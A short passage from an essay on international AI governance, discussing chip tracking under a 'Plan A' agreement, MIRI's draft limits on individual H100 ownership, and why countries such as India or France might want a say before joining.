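Countries that stayed out of Plan A could read the published research without accepting the obligations, so the plan would also need to control chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends chip tracking against critics who compare it to an Orwellian dystopia. The comparison seems exaggerated for limits like MIRI's, which would let individuals own up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025.

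Plan A gives other countries more reason to join than MIRI's draft does, because their companies could reach the frontier alongside American and Chinese ones. MIRI's draft offers supervised access to chips and existing AI, but gives the US and China a veto over nearly every important decision. A country such as India or France might reasonably ask for a seat on the council before it agreed to stop.
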